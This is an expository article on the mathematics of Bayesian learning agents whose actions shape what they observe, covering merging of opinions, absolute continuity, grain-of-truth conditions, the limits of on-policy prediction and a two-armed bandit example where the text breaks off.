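# When Learning Agents Come to Predict an Environment That Their Own Actions Affect

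## The learner, its environment and what counts as predicting correctly

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about how its environment works, assigns each a probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied when agents that start with different probabilities end up making the same predictions, and when those predictions are correct. The best-known result is David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem on the "merging of opinions", which concerns observers who watch the same stream of data, such as a run of coin flips, without influencing it.

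Many learners' actions determine what evidence they see. A firm that sets a price sees how many customers buy at that price but learns nothing directly about the prices it did not set. Its actions may also change what it is trying to predict, for instance when a competitor reacts. This makes prediction harder than it is for a passive observer, and game theorists took up the problem in the 1990s. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if the beliefs of players in a repeated game merge with the truth about how everyone plays, then play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone (recounted in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, Noguchi, 2015). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) combines this line of work with computer science research on agents that learn by trial and error in almost any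 kind of environment. Much of the notation below follows Leike's.

### The loop of action and observation

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation, which may include a numerical reward. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and outgoing data packets, and the observations might be camera images and sensor readings. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far.

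A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. Together they determine the probability of every history. The only general restriction on the environment is that an action cannot affect earlier observations. The next observation may otherwise depend on everything that has happened. For example, a button may wear out, an opponent may retaliate for a much earlier move, or one wrong action may make part of the environment permanently unreachable. Much of the practical literature on reinforcement learning uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. This model fits badly when the environment contains other learners, because a learner's next action depends on more of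 its past than the last step.

The set-up also treats the agent as separate from its environment, which it can affect only through its actions. Leike calls this the dualistic model. He considers it accurate for a chess program but often false for an agent that runs on hardware inside the world it acts on.

The learner's environment can include other agents, so they need no separate treatment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) defines a player's subjective environment as the rules of the game combined with the strategies of all the other players. Together these form a single environment that receives the player's actions and returns observations. In a game between Ann and Bob, Ann's subjective environment includes Bob, and Bob's includes Ann. Despite its name, a subjective environment is determined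 by the actual game and the other players, and the player's beliefs about it may be false.

The reduction also simplifies beliefs. A player may be unsure about both the rules and the other players' policies, but each combination of the two is one subjective environment, so a single prior over subjective environments covers both kinds of uncertainty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach and calls the subjective environment the "personal" environment. If the rules and the other players' policies are all computable, the subjective environment is too, because one program can simulate them together. A learner whose hypotheses include every computable environment can therefore represent computable opponents without a special theory of what an opponent is.

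### Beliefs and how evidence moves them

The true environment is denoted by μ and a hypothesis by ν. Each hypothesis is a complete environment, which assigns a probability to every observation after every history and action. Before the first step, the agent gives each hypothesis a positive prior weight w(ν), and these weights sum to one.

Suppose that after t steps the agent has the history h, made up of actions a₁, a₂, … and observations o₁, o₂, …, and let hₖ stand for the first k steps of it. The probability that environment ν and policy π together produce h is

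P(h; ν, π) = [π(a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) ⋯ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁)] × [ν(o₁ | a₁) · ν(o₂ | h₁, a₂) ⋯ ν(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)]

The left bracket collects the probabilities of the agent's choices and the right bracket the probabilities of what the agent then observed. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by this product and divides by the total over all hypotheses. But ν does not occur in the left bracket. The agent follows the same policy whichever hypothesis is true, so the left bracket is a common factor of the numerator and of every term in the denominator, and it cancels. With L(h; ν) for the right bracket alone, the posterior weight of ν is

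w(ν | h) = w(ν) · L(h; ν) / Σ w(ρ) · L(h; ρ)

where the sum runs over all the agent's hypotheses ρ. This is what it means to treat actions as given. They appear only behind the bar, as conditions, and a hypothesis earns no credit for making them likely. (An agent that treats its own actions as evidence keeps the left bracket in play, and needs a prior over more than environments.)

An agent's policy affects its learning only through the history it produces, so two agents with the same prior and the same history have the same posterior, even if one chose its actions by careful calculation and the other chose them at random.

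To predict the next observation, the agent averages its hypotheses by their current weights:

ξ(o | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(o | h, a)

This average, ξ, is the Bayesian mixture. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) used mixtures of this kind in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* to build a practical agent modelled on AIXI, a theoretical ideal whose hypotheses include every computable environment. A mixture of environments is itself an environment, so a planning method that works for a known environment also works for the mixture. The agent can therefore plan with ξ in place of the unknown μ, and its plans then account for its uncertainty.

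### Two buttons and a lamp

An agent has two buttons and a lamp. Under hypothesis H1, either button lights the lamp with probability 0.8. Under H2, the left button lights it with probability 0.8 and the right button with probability 0.2. The prior assigns each hypothesis probability 0.5.

Suppose the agent presses left and the lamp lights. That outcome has probability 0.8 under both H1 and H2, so both weights are multiplied by 0.8 and, after division by the total, are one half again. If the lamp stays dark, both weights are multiplied by 0.2 and again return to one half. An agent that only ever presses left therefore keeps its posterior at one half forever.

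One press of the right button that lights the lamp gives

w(H1 | right, lit) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A right press that leaves the lamp dark moves the posterior of H1 to 0.2 instead. Each right press multiplies the odds by four in favor of one hypothesis or the other, so two lit presses in a row bring H1 to about 0.94. If the agent presses right only once in a hundred steps on average, "right, lit" as a first step has probability 0.01 × 0.8 under H1 and 0.01 × 0.2 under H2. The policy's factor of 0.01 cancels, so the odds are still four to one, although the agent gets such evidence less often.

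When the agent only presses left, the mixture gives 0.8 for the left button, which is exactly right whichever hypothesis is true, and 0.5 for the right button, which is wrong whichever hypothesis is true. The first is an on-path prediction because it concerns what follows from actions the agent takes, while the second is off-path because it concerns an action the agent does not take. (Reinforcement learning uses the terms on-policy and off-policy for the same contrast.) The agent's records can show perfect on-path accuracy indefinitely, but this has no bearing on the right button.

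The standard guarantee for Bayesian prediction is compatible with this. Veness and colleagues, adapting a proof by Marcus Hutter, show that if the true environment is among the hypotheses, then for any sequence of actions the expected squared errors of the mixture's predictions sum to at most −ln w(μ) over all time. In the lamp example that is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The bound is strong, because errors with a finite sum must shrink toward zero. But it covers only predictions about the actions in the sequence, and it does not determine when the errors occur. Suppose H1 is true and the agent presses left a thousand times before its first right press. It makes no error in those thousand steps. At step 1,001 its forecast is off by 0.3 for "lit" and by 0.3 for "dark", a total squared error of 0.18, the same as if it had pressed right at step one.

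### Weak and strong merging

Predicting correctly can mean several things, and the weaker meanings are much easier to achieve. One meaning, called weak merging, concerns forecasts of the near future. After each history, the agent assigns a probability to every event that the next ten steps, say, will decide, and each of these events also has a true probability. The agent's belief weakly merges with the truth if the largest gap between the two probabilities goes to zero as the history grows, for every fixed number of steps. This must happen with true probability one, so it may fail on a set of histories whose total true probability is zero. Noguchi notes that one-step forecasts become correct exactly when forecasts for every fixed number of steps do, so it is enough to check a single step.

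Strong merging drops the limit on how far ahead events can lie. The largest gap between predicted and true probability must go to zero over all future events, including those that no finite stretch of data can decide, such as "the lamp will light in at most half of all presses in the long run". Strong merging therefore implies weak merging, but the converse fails, as a coin with an unknown, fixed bias shows. A predictor that follows the observed frequency of heads, as Laplace's rule does with a small correction, weakly merges with the truth whatever the bias is. Leike reports that no belief strongly merges with every such coin. For example, a prior that spreads its probability smoothly over all biases gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65. If the true bias is 0.65, that event has true probability one, and no amount of data closes the gap, even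 though the forecast for the next flip gets arbitrarily close to the true probability.

Weak merging is enough for most decisions. Noguchi points out that a player who discounts future payoffs has no use for information about the infinitely distant future, and game theorists have mainly used the weak notion since the mid-1990s. One looser standard, "almost weak merging", allows large forecast errors to recur forever, provided that the share of steps where they occur shrinks to zero. For example, suppose a lamp always lights, and a belief assigns this probability 1 at every step except 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it assigns probability one half. That belief meets the looser standard, but whether it is good enough depends on how much the decisions at those exceptional steps matter.

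Guessing well, however, establishes none of these. Leike gives the example of an event with true probability 1/3 and a learner whose belief is fixed at 1/4. The best guess is always "no" under either probability, so the learner makes exactly as many wrong guesses as someone who knows the true one. But its probabilities never improve, and it would misprice a bet on the event by a quarter of the correct price each time.

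In the acting case, both kinds of merging compare believed and true probabilities of the histories that the agent's own policy generates, so "all future events" means all events in those histories. The agent that only presses left has strongly merged with the truth from the first step, because its believed probabilities match the true ones for every event, however remote, when it keeps pressing left. Strong merging requires accurate predictions further into the future than weak merging does, but no more accuracy about actions the agent does not take.

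### Agreement between agents and agreement with the truth

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns two probability distributions over the same endless stream of data. If every event with positive probability under the second also has positive probability under the first (the second is then absolutely continuous with respect to the first), the two strongly merge with probability one under the second. The theorem is about learning the truth when the second distribution is the true one, and about consensus when it is another agent's belief. In the latter case, consensus is certain only under that agent's belief. For both agents to be sure that they will come to agree, each must give positive probability to every event that the other does.

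QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates the difference between the two readings with two agents who watch the same coin, whose true chance of heads is 0.65. A sceptic's prior puts that chance at about 0.11, and an optimist's puts it at about 0.89. Their forecasts for the next flip both approach 0.65, and after 600 flips they differ by only about 0.01. At that point, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event over the whole future is still 0.23, down from 0.99. This gap keeps falling towards zero, but halving it takes roughly four times as many flips. The agents strongly merge with each other, but neither strongly merges with the truth, because both give probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.65. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to a coin with this fixed bias, so the lecture uses a different theorem to show that the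 agents converge.

Here the shared near-term forecasts are at least correct. When agents act, they can agree and still be wrong. For example, two agents at the lamp might both have a prior of 0.99 on H2 and press only left. They will always agree completely, and both will give the right button a probability of 0.206, although the correct figure is 0.8 if H1 is true. Agents can just as easily keep disagreeing, because the consensus theorem assumes that they see the same data, and agents who act differently do not. If two agents start with a prior of one half on each hypothesis, one that presses right will soon find out which is true, while one that presses only left will stay at one half.

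### From correct values to correct choices

An agent that acts for reward needs above all to predict how well its policy will do. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Usually, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the total is scaled to stay between 0 and 1 when each reward lies in that range. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1, its expected values under two distributions differ by at most the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. So strong merging implies that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value becomes correct, however rewards are discounted.

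Weak merging implies the same if a fixed number of steps always carries nearly all the weight. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of it, and with γ = 0.99, the next 459 do. Some discount schemes lack this property. If the weights fall off as a power of time, the number of future steps that matter to the agent grows over time, and forecasts that are good for any fixed number of steps may not reach far enough ahead. Leike proves that a Bayesian mixture over countably many hypotheses avoids this problem if one of them is the true environment. The value estimate then converges to the true value for any policy the agent follows.

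A correct value estimate does not imply merging. If the agent receives the same reward whether or not the lamp lights, its value estimate is right from the start, however bad its forecasts about the lamp are. An agent with a correct value estimate can also behave badly. Suppose we change the example so that the right button works with probability 0.9 under H1, and a lit lamp gives a reward of 1. At even odds, the agent expects 0.55 from the right button and 0.8 from the left. If it cares only about the next reward, it presses left forever. If H1 is true, it misses out on 0.1 reward per step on average, even though its estimate of what its own policy earns is exact.

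Complete learning requires the agent's belief to concentrate on the true environment, so its off-path predictions become correct too. With countably many hypotheses, this implies strong merging under every policy the agent might adopt from then on, because a mixture that gives weight 0.99 to the truth assigns every event a probability within 0.01 of the true one. With a continuum of hypotheses, the implication is weaker. The two observers of the coin concentrate their beliefs around 0.65 but merge only weakly with the truth. Strong merging does not imply complete learning even in the simplest case, since the agent that only presses left merges strongly but learns nothing about the right button.

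Optimal behaviour is a separate matter from prediction, and it is hard to define for an unknown environment. Leike considered eight candidate definitions. One is acting optimally from the first step, which requires knowledge the agent does not yet have. Another is that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but every policy meets this condition when the environment may be any computable one. A third is maximising expected reward under the agent's own beliefs, but then any flaw in the prior carries over. Leike retains asymptotic optimality, which means that the value of the agent's policy approaches the value of the best policy for the true environment.

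Complete learning over countably many hypotheses leads to optimal behaviour, provided that the agent follows the policy it ranks highest. Once its estimate of every policy's value is off by at most 0.01, that policy is within 0.02 of the best. But optimal behaviour does not require complete learning. In the original example, with the right button at 0.8 or 0.2, pressing left forever is optimal under both hypotheses, so the agent can behave optimally without learning which one is true.

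Asymptotic optimality also compares policies from the agent's actual history. If an early press has burnt out the lamp for good, every policy earns zero from then on, so the agent that pressed the button counts as optimal.

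## Checking that the prior allows for the truth

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by a likelihood, so no observation can raise a probability that starts at zero. The first thing to check about a Bayesian learner is therefore whether its prior rules out what will happen.

The exact requirement is absolute continuity, which means that the belief gives positive probability to every event on the agent's path that has positive true probability. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, such a belief strongly merges with the truth.

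The condition covers endless sequences as well as finite ones, which makes it harder to meet than it looks. Suppose an observer is certain that a coin is fair, but the coin always lands heads. This belief gives every finite run of heads a positive probability, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for 100 heads. But it gives the endless run probability zero, when the true probability is one, so the condition fails. The observer will always give the next flip even odds, however many heads come up.

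### Why the theorem holds

Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 proof follows a single number, the ratio of the true probability of the history so far to its believed probability:

R(h) = L(h; μ) / L(h; ξ)

As before, L is the probability of the observations given the actions, so the agent's policy has already cancelled out.

By the agent's own predictions, the expected next value of the ratio R always equals its present value. An observation o multiplies R by μ(o)/ξ(o), and the agent assigns o probability ξ(o), so the expected multiplier is the sum of ξ(o) · μ(o)/ξ(o) over all observations, which is the sum of μ(o), or 1. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and by Doob's convergence theorem, a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one.

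That guarantee holds under the agent's belief, and by absolute continuity it also holds under the truth. The event that R grows without limit has probability zero under the belief, so its true probability is also zero. R cannot shrink to zero either, because the true environment rarely produces histories that are far less probable in truth than under the belief. R therefore converges to a finite, positive limit.

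Once R has nearly stopped moving, the belief and the truth must agree about the near future. The ratio of their probabilities for the next ten observations, for instance, is just R after those ten steps divided by R before them. For events anywhere in the remaining future, QuantEcon derives the largest gap between true and believed probability as

gap after h = E[ |R∞ − R(h)| ] / (2 · R(h))

where R∞ is the limit and the expectation uses the agent's current belief. The numerator goes to zero as the ratio settles, while the denominator stays away from zero, so the gap vanishes.

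In the lamp example, suppose H1 is true, the agent gives each hypothesis a weight of one half, and it presses right. R starts at 1, rises to 1.6 after one lit press and 1.88 after two, and settles at 2. If the agent presses only left, R stays at 1. R settles in both cases, so the on-path forecasts become correct. For the believer in the fair coin, by contrast, R doubles with every flip.

Strong merging also requires absolute continuity, at least for an agent whose belief never gives probability zero to a finite history that can occur. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gives a short proof. Suppose some event A has positive true probability, but the agent gives it probability zero. Suppose also that a forecaster knows the true environment and that A will happen. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the forecaster's probabilities merge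 with the true ones on almost every history in which A happens. But the forecaster always gives A probability one and the agent always gives it zero, so the agent's probabilities cannot also merge with the true ones.

### When two observers must agree

Critics of Bayesian methods complain that priors are subjective. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe the usual reply, which is that agents with sufficiently similar priors reach consensus in the long run when they receive the same evidence. In the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, "sufficiently similar" means that one prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and the reverse need not hold.

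In an example from QuantEcon's lecture, two observers watch the same coin. The narrow observer is sure that the chance of heads is below one half and spreads belief evenly over that range. The broad observer spreads belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1. Every event that is possible for the narrow observer is also possible for the broad one, so the narrow observer is certain that they will come to agree. But the broad observer gives agreement a probability of only one half.

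The largest gap between the two observers' forecasts, over all future events, equals the broad observer's current probability that the coin favors heads. If the true chance of heads is 0.3, the gap falls to zero. If it is 0.7, the gap rises to one, and the narrow observer's belief concentrates just below one half, so even their forecasts for the next flip stay about 0.2 apart. QuantEcon simulated 40 coins drawn from the broad prior. After 3,000 flips, the gap was within 0.004 of either zero or one for every coin.

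Two observers can both be sure that they will eventually agree if each gives positive weight to every hypothesis on the same finite or countably infinite list. The sizes of the weights affect how long agreement takes but not whether they agree.

### What a small prior weight costs

Absolute continuity ensures that forecast errors die out, but it doesn't bound their total in advance. If the true environment has a known prior weight w, then w gives such a bound, as it did for the squared errors in the lamp example. The belief ξ is a weighted sum that includes the true environment with weight w, so it gives every history at least w times its true probability, and R never exceeds 1/w.

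To turn this into a bound on errors, we can measure the error at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the true probability of the next observation divided by the believed one. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. R is the product of these ratios over all steps so far, so its logarithm is their sum, and

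total expected error over n steps = E[ln R(hₙ)] ≤ ln(1/w)

With w = 1/1000, the total expected error over all time is at most 6.9 nats, so at most 69 steps can have an expected error above 0.1 nats.

If a forecast has an error of 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the gap in the probability of any event is at most about 0.22, the square root of half the error. Someone who needs forecasts within 0.05 must set the threshold at 0.005 nats, and as many as 1,381 steps may exceed it.

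The bound grows slowly as the weight w shrinks. Reducing w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound, to 13.8 nats. If a prior gives weight 2⁻ᴷ to a hypothesis that takes K bits to write down, each bit adds 0.69 nats, so the bound for a truth that takes 1,000 bits is 693 nats. This is a reason to include many hypotheses, since the loss can be unlimited if the true one is left out.

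If the true environment is deterministic, the same reasoning limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the agent always guesses the observation it considers most likely. When it guesses wrong, it had assigned the actual observation a probability of at most one half, so R at least doubles. With w = 1/1000, R cannot exceed 1,000, so the agent makes at most nine wrong guesses in its lifetime.

### Weaker conditions and what they guarantee

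Positive weight on the true environment is the strongest of several conditions that people have studied. The table lists them from strongest to weakest and shows how each one limits R.

| Condition | Ratio of truth to belief, R | Forecasts that become correct |
|---|---|---|
| The true environment has prior weight w | At most 1/w, whatever the policy | The whole future, under any policy |
| Grain of truth on the agent's path | At most 1/w under the policy it follows | The whole future, under that policy |
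| Absolute continuity on the agent's path | Settles, but with no limit known in advance | The whole future, under that policy |
| Each new step changes R by a factor that approaches 1 | May grow forever, but ever more smoothly | Any fixed number of steps ahead |
| Weight near the truth, however narrowly we define "near" | Grows more slowly than any exponential | The next step, except on a vanishing share of steps |

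An agent's belief contains a grain of truth if it is a mixture in which the true distribution over the agent's histories has positive weight. This can happen even when the true environment has no weight. Suppose H1 is true, but an agent is certain of H2 and presses only the left button. The two hypotheses agree about that button, so the agent's belief about its own histories is exactly right. If it switched to the right button, it would forecast the lamp at 0.2 when the true chance is 0.8. R would then grow by a typical factor of 2.3 per press, and no number of presses would correct the belief. A belief can therefore contain a grain of truth under one policy but not another, unless it gives the true environment positive weight, which guarantees a grain of truth under every policy the agent might adopt.

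Absolute continuity can hold without a grain of truth. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails and is fair from then on, and an observer believes it is fair from the start. Each head before the first tails multiplies R by 4/3, so after ten of them R is about 18. Since the opening run of heads can be arbitrarily long, R has no upper limit, and the belief cannot give the true distribution any positive weight. But with probability one, tails eventually comes up, and after that the belief is exactly right and R stays constant.

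If a coin's bias is unknown, a smooth prior merges only weakly with the truth, and R grows without limit. With a uniform prior and a true chance of heads of 0.65, R grows roughly as the square root of the number of flips, reaching about 8 after 100 flips and about 84 after 10,000 if the share of heads is close to 0.65. Near-term forecasts still become correct because each further flip changes R by a factor closer and closer to 1.

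In this example the prior gives no weight to the exact bias, but it gives some to every interval around it. Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky showed in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) that a belief diffused around the truth achieves almost weak merging, in which large errors become rare but need not stop.

In the lamp example, large next-step errors can recur forever even though the prior has weight in every neighborhood of the truth. Suppose the lamp always lights, and the prior puts half its weight on ordinary hypotheses under which each press fails with some fixed probability. These probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the hypotheses have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. However close to the truth we require a hypothesis to be, some of these are that close at every step. The other half of the weight is on an odd hypothesis, the belief used earlier to illustrate almost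 weak merging, under which the lamp is certain to light except on presses 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it has even odds.

The ordinary hypotheses lose a little likelihood at every press, while the odd one loses half of its likelihood at long intervals. By press 100 the agent gives the odd hypothesis more than 99.99 per cent of its belief. It therefore gives the lamp even odds on that press, and again on press 1,000 and every later power of ten. The forecasts go wrong because R grows in jumps, even though its total just after press 10,000 is only 32, well below the 84 that the uniform prior reaches over the same number of flips.

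The prior must also give weight to hypotheses that stay close to the truth, because those that match only its beginning give no protection. Suppose instead that under hypothesis k the lamp is certain to light on every press before press k and has a one-half chance of lighting on each press from k onwards, and give this hypothesis weight 2⁻ᵏ. For any number of presses, some hypotheses are exactly right throughout. Yet after 99 lit presses the agent gives the next one a 49.5 per cent chance of failing, and this figure rises towards one half as the lamp keeps lighting.

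These distinctions matter when choosing a prior for a real system. A mixture of all computable hypotheses strongly merges with every computable source of data, but no program can compute the mixture. The speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, is computable. However, it is known to achieve only almost weak merging, and only for sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

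### How fast beliefs merge

When the evidence clearly separates a few hypotheses, an agent quickly identifies the true one. In the original lamp example, an agent that keeps pressing the right button multiplies the odds on the true hypothesis by about 2.3 per press, so its errors shrink exponentially.

*The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that, under absolute continuity, the gap between predicted and true next-step probabilities shrinks at the rate 1/√t or faster, except on a set of steps whose share goes to zero. When the true environment has positive weight in the prior, this follows from the error bound. The errors in nats have a finite sum, so the share of steps with an error above 1/t nats must go to zero. On all other steps, the gap in probability is below 1/√t by Pinsker's inequality.

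As a partial converse, absolute continuity must hold if next-step errors shrink at the rate 1/t. Both rates are sharp, so if errors shrink at a rate between them, that rate alone does not generally determine whether the belief is absolutely continuous.

An example from QuantEcon shows why this difference matters. The data are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster believes that the mean at step m is 2/m, and another that it is 2/√m. By a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, absolute continuity here requires the squares of the believed means to have a finite sum, which is true for 2/m but not for 2/√m. After 100 steps, the first forecaster's probabilities are off by at most 0.008 for the next draw and 0.08 for the whole future. The second forecaster's are off by at most 0.08 for the next draw but by as much as 1 for the whole future, and that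 error never shrinks.

Even where merging is certain, it can take a long time. QuantEcon also simulated its sceptic and optimist on 80 coins drawn from the sceptic's prior. Their largest disagreement about the whole future averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and was still 0.30 after 2,000. The slowest cases were coins that landed heads less than 0.4 per cent of the time, which the optimist's prior treats as almost impossible. The expected gap can also grow before it closes. In a five-outcome example in the same lecture, the first observation raises it from 0.20 to 0.23, and the second removes it.

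### The betting argument and the case against absolute continuity

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, doubted that it is reasonable to assume a belief is absolutely continuous. To show how strong the condition is, they proved the Blackwell–Dubins theorem in a different way, using bets instead of likelihood ratios.

Suppose Paula is sure that a coin is fair and Quentin is sure that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. They agree that Paula pays Quentin 9 dollars for each head and Quentin pays Paula 11 dollars for each tail. Paula expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 dollar per flip, and Quentin expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 dollar per flip. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning a dollar per flip on average in the long run, so each is certain of an outcome that the other considers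 impossible.

The general proof constructs such bets from any persistent disagreement. Suppose Quentin gives positive probability to histories on which the two never stop disagreeing. Miller and Sanchirico show that there must then be infinitely many times when the two probabilities for some event differ by more than a fixed margin ε. They also show that one can choose events that will be decided in a finite number of steps.

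On each such occasion, Paula and Quentin bet on the event. If Paula's probability for it is p and Quentin's is q, Quentin pays Paula (2 − p − q)/(p − q) if it happens and −(p + q)/(p − q) if it does not, where a negative payment means that Paula pays Quentin. Each then expects to win one dollar, and no payment exceeds 2/ε. They make a new bet only after the previous one is decided, which keeps the outcomes uncorrelated. Since the stakes are also bounded, a law of large numbers applies. On the histories where they keep disagreeing, Quentin is certain that he will win on average, and Paula is certain that he will not. Quentin therefore gives positive probability to something that Paula rules out, which contradicts absolute continuity.

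Absolute continuity requires Paula and Quentin to agree about the long-run outcome of every possible series of bets. If Paula is certain that a running statistic will converge to a particular value, Quentin must be certain of it too, for every statistic that anyone could define. Miller and Sanchirico consider this an extreme demand. They point out that a prior over endless sequences amounts to a list of next-step forecasts, one for each finite history. If two people filled in their lists at random, nothing would make their forecasts agree for later histories. Bayes' rule would not help, because it only converts the prior into these forecasts.

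They think absolute continuity seems mild because people are used to finite problems. With finitely many possibilities, an even spread of probability rules nothing out. Over infinite sequences of coin flips, an even spread is the belief that the coin is fair, and it gives probability zero to any long-run frequency of heads other than one half. Absolute continuity is easy to satisfy if attention is restricted to a countable list of hypotheses, but they think this doesn't solve the problem, because one must already know a great deal to be sure that the truth is on the list. In a game, a player's best reply to the strategies on a list may not be on the list, a difficulty that arises whenever several learners try to predict one another. They conclude that no mild regularity condition on priors will produce convergence, and that researchers should propose substantive restrictions based on how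 people actually form beliefs.

It is hard to dispute their central point that assuming absolute continuity amounts to assuming strong merging, since each implies the other. But some restriction is unavoidable. For any forecaster of a binary sequence, there is a sequence that at every step takes the value the forecaster considers less likely (or a fixed value when the two are tied). The forecaster is wrong at every step, although the sequence follows a definite rule.

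But the objection has less force for near-term forecasts. Sandroni gives an example in which absolute continuity fails completely and the players still learn. Two players repeatedly choose between a good action and a poor one. Both earn 2 if both choose the good action, 1 if both choose the poor one, and nothing otherwise. Each player thinks the other chooses the good action with a fixed probability, and starts with a uniform prior over that probability. The good action has the higher expected payoff if the other player's chance of choosing it is above one third. Both players start with an estimate of one half, so both choose it in the first round and in every later one. Each gives probability zero to the other choosing it forever, which is what happens, but after 99 rounds each gives the other a 99 per cent chance of choosing it again.

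A small change to the beliefs fixes this. Suppose each player keeps the original belief for 99 rounds and is certain of the good action after that. The altered belief gives the actual course of play a probability of 1/100, so absolute continuity holds, and its forecasts for the next round never differ from the original ones by more than 0.01. Sandroni's condition of "almost absolute continuity" requires that such a change can keep these forecasts within any margin of the originals, however small, and that the players' strategies remain nearly optimal under the altered beliefs. The main theorem is that this condition is necessary and sufficient for near-term forecasts and play to converge to a Nash equilibrium, provided players who randomize never use arbitrarily small probabilities.

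Sandroni's result that a repair exists whenever play converges shows that absolute continuity excludes less than Miller and Sanchirico's argument suggests, but it does not give a way to verify the condition. The proof replaces the belief with the truth from some date onwards, which only someone who already knew the truth could do.

One can also answer the objection to countable lists by asking whether a single belief could merge with every member of a set of possible truths, as Noguchi does for weak merging. Daniil Ryabko proved in 2010 that if any belief strongly merges with every member of a set, then so does a Bayesian mixture of countably many of the set's members. A suitable countable list therefore achieves strong merging whenever any other method could. One still has to choose the set. For someone designing a learner, this choice is an assumption about the environment, such as that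 it is computable, which one can state and argue about. The assumption is much harder to defend for the people Miller and Sanchirico were concerned with, whose priors nobody designed.

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, drops the assumption about the truth. If two forecasters issue probabilities for the entire infinite future at each step, either their forecasts converge, in the sense of strong merging, or at least one forecaster is discredited. A forecaster is discredited when someone betting at the forecaster's own odds, without ever risking debt, becomes infinitely rich. Miller and Sanchirico used such bets to cast doubt on merging, but here they expose a bad forecaster. So if two learners with different priors see the same data and their forecasts never converge, at least one of them is failing and can be identified by its betting losses, even if nobody knows the true probabilities.

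## Finding what the agent's own choices leave untested

If the agent's prior gives the true environment positive weight, its forecasts become correct along whatever path it takes. But the agent can remain wrong forever about actions it does not take, even if it acts optimally given its beliefs.

### Why accuracy does not extend to other policies

For a fixed policy π, an acting agent is like an observer watching a stream of data. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, its belief ξ therefore strongly merges with the true environment μ, and its estimate of its own policy's value becomes correct. Leike calls this on-policy value convergence. With V(π; ν, h) for the value that π would have after history h if ν were the true environment, the bound behind it is

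|V(π; ξ, h) − V(π; μ, h)| ≤ the largest gap between ξ and μ after h, over all future events under π

The same policy π appears in every term. To judge an alternative policy π′, the agent needs V(π′; ξ, h), and the error in that estimate depends on the gap under π′. The theorem applies to π′ too, but it guarantees only that this gap closes along the histories that π′ generates, and an agent that follows π does not generate them. After a thousand presses of the left button, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's errors will eventually vanish if it switches to the right button and keeps pressing it. The forecast it uses to decide whether to switch may still be wrong.

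Results for two other ways of forming forecasts also cover only the policy that the agent follows. Leike proves value convergence for a learner that uses only one hypothesis at a time, the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. For the speed prior, the average error in value goes to zero over time where the prior achieves almost weak merging and the agent's planning horizon is bounded.

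If the agent always follows the policy it ranks highest, only underestimates reduce its reward in the long run. Its estimate for its own policy becomes correct, and its estimates for other policies are no higher. So if another policy is better by 0.1, the agent must be underestimating that policy by at least about 0.1. The agent tends to correct overestimates because it acts on them and receives less reward than it predicted.

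To find what an agent has left untested, one can look for pairs of hypotheses that give the same probabilities to everything it has observed. The odds between two such hypotheses stay as they were in the prior, as with H1 and H2 when the agent presses only left. If the two disagree about an action the agent might take, the agent has only its prior to choose between them.

### A risky arm that the agent never tries

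The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which each action, or "arm", yields a reward drawn from a fixed distribution and has no other effect. Suppose a safe arm always yields 0.5, and a risky arm yields either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent assigns probability 0.1 to the first possibility and 0.9 to the second.

One try reveals which kind of arm it is. If the arm is good, the agent stays with it and earns 1 forever. If it is bad, the agent earns nothing on that step and returns to the safe arm. With discount factor γ, and with values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, the two plans are worth

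- never trying: 0.5
- trying once: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × γ × 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.45γ

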